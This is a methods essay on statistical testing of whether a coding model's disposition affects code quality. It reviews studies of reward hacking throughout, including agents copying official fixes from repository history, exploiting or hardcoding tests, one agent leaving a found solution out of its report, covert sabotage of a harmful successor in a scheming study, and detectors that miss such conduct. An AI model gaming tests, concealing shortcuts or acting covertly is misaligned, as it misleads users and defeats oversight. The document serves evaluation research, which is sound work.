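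### When only harm matters

Someone replacing a model usually doesn't mind if the new one is better, so they can use a non-inferiority test, which drops one of the two one-sided tests and checks only whether the new model is worse by the margin or more. It needs fewer tasks, as the last row of the table shows.

Non-inferiority and equivalence tests can give very different results when the new option is an improvement. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a method for deciding whether an AI model can replace human annotators. In its simulations, a model that was better than the humans passed the non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time. Under an equivalence rule, with nothing else changed, it passed only 3.0% of the time, because equivalence also requires that the model not be meaningfully better.

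The same data can give different answers depending on which version is tested for being worse. Suppose a team already uses the test-focused version and worries that the careful one will pass fewer tasks. In the invented data, the one-sided test rejects the hypothesis that the careful version is at least 10 points worse, with a p-value of 0.044, though it would not do so at the stricter 0.025 level. Forty attempts are enough for this claim only because the careful version happened to do better. If the team instead wants to show that the test-focused version is not at least 10 points worse, the p-value is 0.63.

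The term "non-inferior" can also mislead, because a new drug that passes such a test may still be somewhat worse than the old one. First10EM's *You don't understand non-inferiority trials and neither do I*, a post on an emergency-medicine blog, suggests that investigators should say they are willing to accept outcomes up to a certain percentage worse to save money or simplify the treatment. If the supposed benefit is lower toxicity, the post argues, they should run a trial that shows lower toxicity. For the coding models, a team would say that it accepts up to 10 more failures per 100 tasks in exchange for a stated saving.

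### The objection that equivalence tests are too hard to pass

A researcher may reasonably worry that few studies are large enough to pass an equivalence test. *Nothing to See Here* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018, since revised) addresses this worry for a common method in health policy. Researchers estimate a new law's effect by comparing the change in outcomes where it applied with the change where it did not. This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law, so researchers check whether the trends were parallel before it.

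Those checks often repeat the error of accepting a null hypothesis. Bilinski and Hatfield reviewed 51 such papers from two leading medical journals. In 18 of them, the researchers tested for a difference in slope and treated the trends as parallel if the p-value was above 0.05. A study with little data easily passes this check, though it would usually fail an equivalence or non-inferiority test. A very large study can fail the check because of a trivial difference.

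Bilinski and Hatfield instead set the margin on the error in the law's estimated effect, because few people know how large a difference in slopes is tolerable, but many have a view about how large an error in the effect they would tolerate. They estimate the effect twice, once assuming parallel trends and once with a more flexible model that allows the trends to differ, and test whether the two estimates differ by less than the margin. They prove that, in a simple case where the trends are parallel, a one-sided version of this test has more power than the flexible model has to detect an effect as large as the margin. A study can therefore be too small to estimate the effect well with the flexible model and still be able to rule out a large error from assuming parallel trends.

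This only partly resolves the worry. Power still falls as the margin narrows or the true violation approaches the margin, and it is lower for two-sided equivalence tests. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a review of the method, says such tests improve on the standard checks, but that passing one does not guarantee a valid confidence interval for the law's effect. It recommends a sensitivity analysis over violations of different sizes.

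The same approach is useful when a coding evaluation is too small for an equivalence test. A team can ask whether any difference between −9 and +39 points would change its choice of model. It might not if an engineer will rewrite the test-focused version's code anyway. But if the code goes straight to customers, the upper half of that range is unacceptable and the team needs more tasks.

### Claims that compressed models lose nothing

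Developers often compress a language model, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, and then claim that the smaller model performs as well as the original, which is a claim of equivalence. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (August 2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Singh fixed the rules and the list of claims before calculating any verdicts, and later excluded one claim because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source.

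None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number describing the result. None released the answers to individual questions, which a reader would need to rerun the comparison. Singh therefore applied a margin of 2 points to all 16 and calculated how many test questions would be needed to support each claim.

Five claims came with too little information for this calculation or used a score it does not cover. Of the other 11, only the claim in the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ was based on too few questions (1,838, when it needed 2,010). Even this shortfall is uncertain, because the number needed depends on how often the two models disagreed on individual questions, which no source reported. Singh estimated this rate at 13% from similar comparisons. If it were below 11.9%, the GPTQ paper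 would have had enough questions.

An earlier version of the audit counted four claims as having samples that were too small. Singh had used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, but withdrew the count because an observed result is not a standard set beforehand. The main fault of these claims is that nobody defined "negligible". The corrected audit gives little support to the idea that they rest on small samples.

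The sample sizes required in the audit are somewhat too low for a two-sided claim. Singh's formula uses 0.84 standard errors where the derivation above uses 1.28. The smaller value is correct if only one of the two tests can fail, but when the true difference is zero, either test can fail, and the formula gives about 60% power instead of the intended 80%. The correct requirements are about 39% higher, or roughly 2,780 questions for the GPTQ paper. Some of the ten claims that passed might therefore also fall short. Singh's figures are right for the one-sided claim that compression lowers scores by less than 2 points, which is probably what most users care about.

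Singh also analyzed 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one test. These comparisons were often much smaller than the evaluations behind the audited claims.

| | Equivalent within 2 points | Not shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | 11 | 379 |
| No significant difference | 110 | 1,207 |

*Counts worked out from Singh's totals.*

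In about 71% of the comparisons, the data could show neither a difference nor equivalence. Of the 1,317 non-significant results, 110 justified the conclusion that compression was harmless.

Even a larger test would leave some doubt, because a compressed model's score can depend on the sample of text used to calibrate the compression. Singh compressed four models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five different random samples of calibration text. On five of eight combinations of model and test, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. A claim about a method therefore requires equivalence tests on several compressed copies, because a test on one copy is evidence only about that copy.

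## What experiments on AI-written code have found

Few experiments both change a model's disposition and score its code with hidden tests. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, the steering study of Qwen3.6-27B from the first section, does both. It found no significant difference in coding performance, although the same steering changed much of the model's other behavior.

### A null result on 100 coding tasks

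The experimenters steered the model toward a script or a human as its evaluator while it worked on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems from real repositories. They used the first 100 of its 731 public tasks, which came from 11 repositories. The model worked as an agent that could run commands and Python code, and it had one attempt of at most 110 minutes per task. Hidden tests then determined whether the code passed. Performance did not differ significantly between steering toward the script and equally strong steering toward the human.

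Both arms attempted the same tasks, so the statistical power depends on how often their results differed. A plausible guess is 20% to 30% of tasks, given that the tasks were hard and the model sampled its answers randomly and made a single attempt at each.

| Tasks on which the arms disagree (assumed) | Least lopsided significant split | Observed difference (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
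|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 15 to 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 25 of 100 | 18 to 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 30 of 100 | 21 to 9 | 12 | 15 |

*The splits come from the exact paired test, and the last column from the normal approximation with 80% power.*

The null result is therefore fairly good evidence against a 15-point effect but very weak evidence against a 5-point one. If the arms disagreed on 25 tasks, a true difference of 5 points would reach significance only about one time in six. An analysis that ignored the pairing would be even less sensitive, with a minimum detectable difference of about 20 points at pass rates near 50%.

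The study also could not have shown that the difference was negligible, unless the equivalence margin was wide. Even if both arms had passed the same number of tasks, the 90% interval would have run from about −8 to +8 points. With one attempt per task and the arms disagreeing on 25% of tasks, having an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points would require about 860 shared tasks, more than the public benchmark contains.

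### When the agent looked up the answer

The experimenters also discovered a flaw in their setup. Each task's environment still contained the repository's later history, including the change that fixed the problem. They audited the transcripts and found that the agent looked up this history in 6 of 100 attempts when they steered it toward the human, 15 when they steered it toward the script, and 11 in the condition between. An agent that copies the official fix should pass the hidden tests, but this isn't evidence that it can write code that generalizes.

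The lookups may have raised one arm's score more than the other's. If every lookup turned a failure into a pass, the arm steered toward the script would have 15 undeserved passes and the arm steered toward the human would have 6, so equal scores would hide a true gap of 9 points. If only a third of the lookups in each arm changed the result, the hidden gap would be 3 points. Dropping these attempts would not solve the problem, because an agent probably looks for the answer more often when a task is hard. The experimenters would have to delete the later history and run the tasks again.

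The strength of evidence for a difference in lookups, 15 tasks against 6, depends on how many tasks prompted a lookup in both arms. If none did, the exact paired p-value is 0.08. If all six tasks in the smaller group were also in the larger one, it is 0.004. Either way, the direction of the difference fits the idea that a model steered toward automated grading is quicker to take a shortcut.

Other models have also consulted repository history. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a coding agent that found a task's reference solution in the history, which the task did not forbid consulting. The agent used the solution, but its report to the user mentioned neither the solution nor the history. Hidden tests alone would not have revealed this, so an experiment on coding dispositions needs an audit of the transcripts as well as a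 score.

### What the same steering changed

Steering toward the script also made the agent work for more turns per attempt on SWE-Bench Pro. Outside coding, the effects were often large. In two invented workplace scenarios, one about causing a death and the other about corporate espionage, steering toward the script made the model behave worse, and steering toward the human made it behave better. In text-based adventure games, steering toward the script increased power-seeking and physical harm but reduced deception. The experimenters reported every evaluation they tried, not just those with the most striking results.

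The evaluation closest to the coding question was School of Reward Hacks, whose tasks each state a grading rule. When steered toward the human, the model was more willing to give a better answer even if it would score lower under the rule. This is a change in the disposition of interest, but it isn't evidence about code, because the experimenters had decided in advance to leave out the dataset's coding tasks.

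A reader of the post built a similar vector and repeated several of the tests, adding a random vector of the same size as a control. On School of Reward Hacks, the reader measured how far a model's answers favored the grading rule over general quality. This gap was 5 under fairly strong steering toward the human and 32 under equally strong steering toward the script. The random vector gave gaps of 17 and 14 in its two directions, so the change was not just a side effect of disturbing the model. In the workplace scenarios, however, the random vector at the same strength gave a 94% rate of leaking secrets in one direction and 48% in the other, which makes any single result at that strength hard to interpret.

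The tests in ImpossibleBench contradict the specification. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports, among its less certain results, that the model exploited these tests more when steered toward the human, the opposite of what the experimenters expected. The model usually explained its exploits at length, saying for example that the user had asked for all the tests to pass and there was no other way. The experimenters guess that the model expected the user to read these explanations, which would make the exploit less harmful, and that the steering had also made it more eager to please.

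This result makes it hard to call either arm "test-focused". Steering toward the script led to more lookups of the official fix but fewer exploits of contradictory tests, so the conclusion would depend on which of these an experimenter measured. Researchers studying the coding question should therefore check how their steering changes behavior on coding tasks before calling the arms careful and test-focused.

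The idea behind the study comes from *RL creates split personas*, an August 2026 essay that reports no new experiments. It proposes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, teaches the model to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in a given context. A persona here includes tendencies, such as a willingness to cheat, and beliefs, such as "this is only a simulation". The alternative is that the model has one persona and works out what each grader rewards. Such a model should write different code when its beliefs about the grader change. A model with split personas might write different code only when a task resembles its training, so its behavior in conversation would be a poor guide to its behavior as a coding agent. The proposal is plausible, but the steering results do not show whether it is correct.

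### Whether hidden tests can reveal poor generalization

SpecBench shows that hidden tests can detect code that generalizes badly. If they could not, a null result on them would mean little. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, and subtracted each program's pass rate on hidden tests from its pass rate on visible ones. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden tests revealed very large differences.

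| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler made of memorized test answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database whose features did not work together | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler that Claude built under human supervision | 98% | 83% |

*The supervised compiler was a separate project, developed against a different set of tests.*

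The two compilers from the same run show that a gap need not come from the model's disposition alone. The agent had already written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but a search program kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the one with memorized answers. With a different selection rule, the same model could have delivered the better compiler.

Most of the gaps did not come from deliberate cheating. In the SQL database, the agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each piece worked alone, but the grouping code could not find columns that a join had introduced. The supervised compiler failed mainly by accepting invalid programs. Its developers had tested it on a suite that contained only valid ones.

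Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which is too broad a label for studying dispositions. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones even though they passed nearly as many visible tests, so the gap partly measures ability. SpecBench shows that hidden tests can detect poor generalization, but it can't show how much of it a disposition causes, because it did not compare versions of one model with different dispositions.

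SpecBench suggests looking for an effect in long programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. An experiment that uses only short programs may miss a disposition that causes most of its harm in long ones. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct, since their hidden tests are finite too.

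In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found hidden tests much less useful. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, three commercial agents running models from 2025 produced nine submissions that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that had missed an edge case or run too slowly. The hidden tests also failed to catch three Claude Code submissions that used shortcuts instead of a general solution.

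Asking another AI model to read the code worked better. In this role, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution on the unambiguous problems and missed no known case of cheating. But the whole dataset contained only 12 known cases, and zero misses in 12 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%. Gabor and colleagues also mainly reviewed submissions that one of their methods had flagged, so they could easily have overlooked cases that every method missed.

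The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from their hidden tests. In EvilGenie, the hidden and visible tests were random samples from the same collection, so a shortcut that passed the visible tests often passed the hidden ones too. SpecBench's hidden tests combined features that its visible tests checked separately. SpecBench's design is better for testing whether a disposition harms code, because hidden tests that closely resemble the visible ones can give two arms the same score even when one arm's code is much worse.

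The choice of tasks also affects how often a model has a reason to cheat. In *EvilGenie*, the three agents hardcoded answers on 4, 3 and 2 of the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected valid solutions, but on at most 3 of the 145 unambiguous ones. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar contrast on ImpossibleBench. When they changed one expected answer in each task's tests, GPT-5 exploited the tests in 76% of tasks based on real repositories and in 2.9% of those based on contest problems. The model also had more tools in the repository tasks, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference. An experiment on contest problems alone would have suggested that GPT-5 rarely exploits tests.

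ImpossibleBench does not measure how well a model's code generalizes when the tests are sound. Its comparison of strict and loose prompts gave another null result on that question, since scores on the original tasks did not differ significantly between the two. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Letting the model read but not edit the tests restored performance, though some cheating remained.

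### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Steering and prompts can change several things at once. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, isolated one factor more carefully in July 2026 by changing what a model believed its grader wanted. Their synthetic documents taught one copy of a model that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while the user or developer preferred ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

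grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the other authority prefers them.

A model that ignores its grader should have a gap near zero or below it. Comparing two copies with reversed beliefs also rules out the simpler explanation that a model uses comprehensions more just because its documents mention them, since both copies get documents about both styles.

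To test the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap for one of these, based on gpt-oss-120b, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They then measured checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before safety training. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, while the model's preference between other authorities changed much less. In one honesty evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more at a late checkpoint than at an early one.

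This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model's disposition, and that the disposition can affect the code the model writes. But the experiment measured style and honesty, not generalization. A direct extension would be to teach one copy of a model that the grader runs only the visible tests, teach another copy that it also runs hidden tests, and then score both copies' code on hidden tests. If reward-seeking harms generalization, the first copy should score lower, and the difference should be larger in models with a larger grader gap.

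Anthropic's study of "grader awareness" came closer to ordinary coding work. It examined a version of Claude Mythos 5 that differed in important ways from the released model. Researchers used a tool that describes a model's activations in words to look for signs that the model was representing a grader. These signs appeared mostly in coding environments where another AI model graded behavior and there was a high risk that the model would exploit that grader. Usually the model seemed only to register that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to choose actions to satisfy the grader. Both patterns became more common during training, and the model rarely mentioned either in its visible text.

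The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness, weakly enough that the quality of its output barely changed. They compared the results with a control vector made from two sentences about a train. The model became less likely to present small decisions as judgment calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it was following instructions. The reward it received for its behavior also fell. Anthropic reports that the steering mainly changed presentation, not the content of solutions or the strategy behind them, but its researchers did not quantify the effects on content or strategy.

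That last finding is weaker than a null result for generalization because it comes without hidden-test scores for the steered and unsteered arms, and so has no confidence interval or minimum detectable difference. Anthropic also notes that a direct test of whether grader awareness makes a model more exploitative would steer toward that awareness and look for more exploitative behavior. The Qwen study steered toward a type of grader and looked for such behavior, but it used a much smaller model and a vector that may represent something else.

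### Experiments that suppress or teach cheating

Researchers who try to stop models from cheating often have to check whether their method also harms coding performance. Their results are therefore relevant to the coding question, although these researchers usually ask it in reverse.

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, found a "cheating direction" in a coding model's activations and subtracted it as the model worked on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks.

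| Steering | Cheating rate | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Only while reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| While reading and writing | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Here, as cheating fell, the share of legitimate solutions also fell by roughly 10 points. That drop is only borderline significant if the arms are treated as independent, with p-values of about 0.07 and 0.10 from Fisher's exact test. It is also smaller than the 13 to 15 points that the Qwen study had a good chance of detecting. Strong steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to cheating, so the drop does not show that a tendency to cheat helps a model write good code.

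The thesis also compares the two kinds of steering on the tasks where the model cheated most. The model solved 31.3% of these tasks legitimately when steered during the prompt and 50% when steered throughout. These percentages would fit a subset of 16 tasks, with 5 and 8 solved respectively. If there were 16 tasks, the p-value is about 0.47, so the difference is little evidence that one method preserves ability better.

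A gentler intervention may avoid this cost. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, measured how strongly each of the model's internal states pointed in a hacking direction and intervened only when this strength passed a threshold. If *h* is the model's state, *v* the hacking direction, *p* the strength and *τ* the threshold, the rule is

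new *h* = *h* − max(0, *p* − *τ*) × *v*.

The rule removes only the excess above the threshold and changes nothing below it. In Qwen3.5-27B, Meek and colleagues found that such interventions reduced cheating significantly without a correspondingly significant loss of capability. That is encouraging, but a claim that capability survived needs a margin for how much loss is acceptable, just as it does for a compressed model. Testing this precisely also takes a lot of computing time. The 103 transcripts Meek and colleagues started from took about three hours each on a high-end processor. At that rate, each arm of 400 attempts would take about 1,200 hours.

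To separate cheating from ability, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured cheating on programming problems while the model could edit its evaluator, then measured coding performance without that access. When the experimenters applied their methods in a training environment with no chance to cheat, differences in coding performance stayed within sampling error. If two arms disagreed on 10% of the problems in HumanEval, one of the benchmarks, the minimum detectable difference would be about 7 points, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The design also didn't measure coding performance when the model could reach the tests, which is when a disposition to exploit them may do its damage.

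*Countdown-Code* trained models on number puzzles where they could cheat by tampering with the test that checked their answers. The models then wrote code for HumanEval problems, where they could see some of the tests. Of the solutions that passed those visible tests, 5% to 40% showed signs of exploiting them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4% before training to 41% after. In training, the models had overridden the checker, but on HumanEval they hardcoded answers to the visible tests. This change in technique suggests that they had learned a broader tendency to cheat.

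In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the largest effect on full test suites. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on contest problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass without solving the problem by returning an object that compared as equal to any answer. They used a separate, complete set of tests to measure whether the code worked.

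At first, training improved the code. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. That 37-point fall is far larger than any effect the Qwen steering study could have missed by chance. It shows that training on exploitable tests can ruin generalization, but not how much a general tendency to look for exploits would matter without such training, because the model had also learned specific exploits.

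Beigi and colleagues removed directions in the model's activations that tracked its judgments about correctness, what the tests would accept and how to exploit them. Cheating fell, and the model kept most of its coding accuracy without the exploitable tests. They also switched some models to a reward based on the complete tests. Open cheating declined, but the models could still explain how to exploit the old tests and quickly began cheating again when the old reward returned. A comparison of their code while the complete tests were in use could easily have found little difference.

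## How a disposition can matter when the measured difference is zero

Beigi and colleagues' models kept a disposition to cheat while the complete tests were in use, and a larger sample might not have revealed it. Adding tasks makes the estimate of the measured difference more precise, but it cannot show that the measurement would have detected the disposition.

### Weak manipulations

Suppose that a test-focused disposition really does lower the pass rate from 75% to 60%, but the prompt meant to produce it works in only a third of runs. In the other runs, the model behaves like the careful version. The test-focused arm then passes (1/3) × 60 + (2/3) × 75 = 70% of tasks, and the 15-point effect shrinks to 5. With 150 tasks per arm, power falls from 80% to about 16%, and getting it back to 80% would take about 1,250. (These numbers and the others in this example are invented.)

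An experimenter who knows the share of runs in which the manipulation works can divide the measured difference by that share to estimate the full effect, assuming that the prompt changes nothing in the other runs. The confidence interval has to be divided too. If the manipulation works in one third of runs, an interval of −3 to +7 points becomes −9 to +21, which leaves room for a large effect. Dropping the runs in which the manipulation failed is riskier, because it may have failed mostly on easy tasks or mostly on hard ones, and the arms would no longer be comparable.

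To find out how often the manipulation works, the experimenter needs a manipulation check, which separately measures whether it changed what it was supposed to change. A 2026 study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its operators would not approve of, included such a check. The experimenters gave each model a memo about whether it was under evaluation or in real use, and found that this made almost no difference to how often the models acted covertly. When the memo stated that reviewers would read the logs, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation in 60% to 87% of runs. With a bland note that never mentioned evaluation, the figure was between 0% and 40%, from only ten runs per model. The models had clearly noticed the explicit memo, so the null result is unlikely to have come from their overlooking it.

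A manipulation can also be strong but change the wrong thing. The vector in *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* altered much of the model's behavior, but a reader found that it was almost unrelated to a vector contrasting seeking loopholes with avoiding them. Their cosine similarity was 0.005, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

### Tests that miss bad code

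Hidden tests can miss code that fails to generalize, and they can reject code that works. Their sensitivity is the share of bad code they reject, and their specificity is the share of working code they accept. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for scores from an imperfect AI judge that applies equally well to tests. If a share *f* of an arm's code fails to generalize,

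measured failure rate = *f* × sensitivity + (1 − *f*) × (1 − specificity).

If the tests are equally accurate for both arms, subtracting one arm's rate from the other's gives

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The expression in brackets is called Youden's *J*. Suppose the true failure rates are 25% and 40%, and the hidden tests catch 40% of the bad code without rejecting any working code. *J* is then 0.4, and the measured failure rates are 10% and 16%. The difference shrinks from 15 points to 6, and reaching 80% power requires about 490 tasks per arm instead of 150. If the tests also reject 10% of working code, the difference shrinks to 4.5 points and the number of tasks needed per arm rises to about 1,225.

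A catch rate of 40% is realistic. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then tried to write new tests that the patch would fail and the official fix would pass. The audit lowered the success rate to 58.2%. The patches for the other 41.8% of problems were apparently flawed, and the hidden tests had caught 15.0 of those 41.8 percentage points, or about 36% of the flawed patches.

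That estimate assumes that every patch the auditor overturned was wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which people inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the official fix. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. If the overturned patches in *SWE-Proof* divided in the same way, the hidden tests caught between 37% and 66% of the flawed ones, depending on how many of the undecided patches were wrong. Stricter tests can also be flawed. When one team strengthened the tests for the same 500 problems, it had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of them because those tests depended on details of the official fix.

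*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labeled answers, then correcting the score. For a difference between arms, the correction divides by *J*. This removes the bias but does not restore the lost power, because it also divides the standard error by *J*. The human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these errors carry over into the estimates of the judge's accuracy. In one study cited by Wu and colleagues, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

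### Ceilings and floors

An effect can also shrink because the tasks are too easy or too hard. The invented pass rates of 75% and 60% have an odds ratio of 2. If the tasks are so easy that the careful version passes 98% of them, the same odds ratio gives the test-focused version 96.1%, and detecting the 1.9-point gap takes about 1,220 tasks per arm. If they are so hard that the careful version passes only 2%, the gap is 1 point, and detecting it takes about 2,370 tasks per arm. The odds ratio might differ at other difficulty levels, but a pass rate of 2% cannot fall by 15 points. On very easy tasks, a test-focused model also gains little by writing anything but the correct algorithm.

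*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compared two models on a benchmark called DeepSWE. Neither solved any tasks, so the solve rate could not show a difference between them, and the experimenters gave partial credit for individual tests instead. In the steering study's chess game, the unsteered model cheated every time under one of the original prompts and almost never under the rest, so the experimenters wrote a new prompt that produced some cheating.

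| Obstacle (invented data) | Measured difference (points) | Tasks per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 150 |
| Hidden tests catch 40% of bad code | 6 | 490 |
| Manipulation works in a third of runs | 5 | 1,250 |
| Careful version passes 98% of tasks | 1.9 | 1,220 |
| Manipulation works in a third of runs, and tests catch 40% of bad code | 2 | 3,840 |

With 10,000 tasks per arm, the experiment in the last row would typically produce a 90% interval of about 1.3 to 2.7 points. It would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, although the disposition lowers performance by 15 points whenever it is present. The test would correctly place the measured difference within the margin, but a reader would be badly wrong to conclude the same about the effect of the disposition when it is present.

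### Effects that cancel

Sometimes the measured difference is zero however many tasks are run. Suppose the true failure rates are again 25% for the careful version and 40% for the test-focused one, but the hidden tests catch 40% of the careful version's failures and only 25% of the test-focused version's. Both versions then have a measured failure rate of 10%. If the tests caught only 20% of the test-focused version's failures, its measured rate would be 8% and it would look like the better model. Hidden tests could easily miss more of the test-focused version's failures when they closely resemble the visible tests, as they did in *EvilGenie*.

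Fiedler found the same problem with AI judges. When Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. On math questions, the models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's raw grades put the less accurate model ahead by 4.6 points. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared estimate of the judge's accuracy can make the comparison less accurate, and in one case it produced a confident result in the wrong direction. An experimenter correcting a comparison between dispositions should therefore label a sample of code from each arm.

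Effects can also cancel across tasks. Suppose 80% of tasks offer no shortcut, and on these the test-focused version passes 75%, against 70% for the careful version, because it checks its work against the tests more diligently. On the other 20%, it takes the shortcut and passes 50%, against 70% for the careful version. Both versions pass 70% overall. Comparing the totals can't reveal these effects, however many tasks are run, but about 350 tasks per arm would give 80% power to show that the effect differs between the two kinds of task.

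The experimenter has to choose the kinds of task before seeing the results. Someone who splits a null result into 20 unrelated subgroups has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the disposition has no effect anywhere.

### Tasks that give the disposition no chance to show

If one task in ten offers a shortcut, a disposition that lowers the pass rate on those tasks by 50 percentage points lowers the overall average by only 5. Detecting a 5-point difference takes more than a thousand ordinary tasks per arm. If every task were chosen to offer a shortcut, and the pass rates were 75% and 25%, 20 tasks per arm would give about 82% power, even with Fisher's exact test.

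Small details can affect whether a model detects an opportunity to cheat. In another 2026 experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to speed up a dashboard without changing how it looked, and the information it had showed that the automatic check on appearance was off. In one run it met the speed target by spoiling the charts, then marked the work as ready. The experimenters reran the model many times from a point just before that decision. Adding a notice that the check was back on eliminated the cheating, while a notice that it was still off had at most a minor effect, so an evaluation that kept the check on would have missed this behavior.

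*Countdown-Code* counts cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every visible test would seem never to cheat, when its failures showed only that it could not solve the tasks.

The same study shows how a difference between models can stay hidden until later training. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions to number puzzles written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated. The fine-tuned model's own cheating rate was still close to zero. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for passing the tests, it cheated in 85% to 96% of attempts, depending on the temperature. When the experimenters removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and repeated the reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. A comparison of the two versions before reinforcement learning would probably have found no difference,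 although one of them was already much more likely to learn to cheat.

Hidden-test failures include honest mistakes as well as gaming. Suppose that, among solutions that pass the visible tests, 20% in both arms fail the hidden tests through honest mistakes, and gaming adds another 2% in one arm and 6% in the other. Detecting the difference between the total failure rates, 22% and 26%, takes about 1,790 such solutions per arm. Detecting the difference in gaming by counting gamed solutions directly takes about 370 per arm. A comparison of hidden-test failures can therefore give a null result even when one arm games three times as often as the other.

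To separate gaming from ordinary errors, *Countdown-Code* used a second AI model to look for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The second model's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That is good enough to detect large changes in gaming, but detecting a small change would require accounting for the second model's errors.

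### A detector that missed open responses

The scheming study used a standard detector that worked as designed but still misled its users. In one condition, the model under test kept its own goal but learned that a harmful successor was being deployed alongside it. The detector recorded whether the model secretly sabotaged the successor. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reported covert action in 12% of 60 runs, which made the model look nearly indifferent to the harm. A classifier built afterward also counted open responses, such as objecting in a report and advising against deployment. It showed that Claude had responded in all 60 runs, openly in 88% and covertly in 12%.

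| Model | Runs | Covert action (detector) | Any response (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 12% | 100% |
| Minimax-M3 | 33 | 0% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 25% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 100% | 91% |

*Most of the detector's rates come from subtracting the published gaps, so they may be off by a point.*

The results for Minimax-M3 include a false null. The detector recorded no covert action either when the successor was harmful or in a neutral control condition, so the measured difference was zero. By the classifier's count, the model responded in 79% of runs with a harmful successor and about 5% of control runs. The experimenters had nearly dropped Minimax-M3 from the study because it seemed to do nothing.

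The detector correctly showed that Claude rarely acted in secret, but it was a mistake to use covert action to measure whether the model reacted at all. Similarly, a coding experiment that counted only edits to the test files could miss a test-focused model that hardcoded its answers instead.

The study also produced a false positive. OpenAI's o1 seemed to act covertly much more often when it believed nobody was watching. The gap was 40 points, the largest in the project. In the affected scenarios, an output file began as an empty list. The scoring program read this file on the model's first turn, when the model had only looked around, and recorded a violation because the required items were missing. One flagged turn marked the whole run as a violation. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and after the correction o1's gap was zero.

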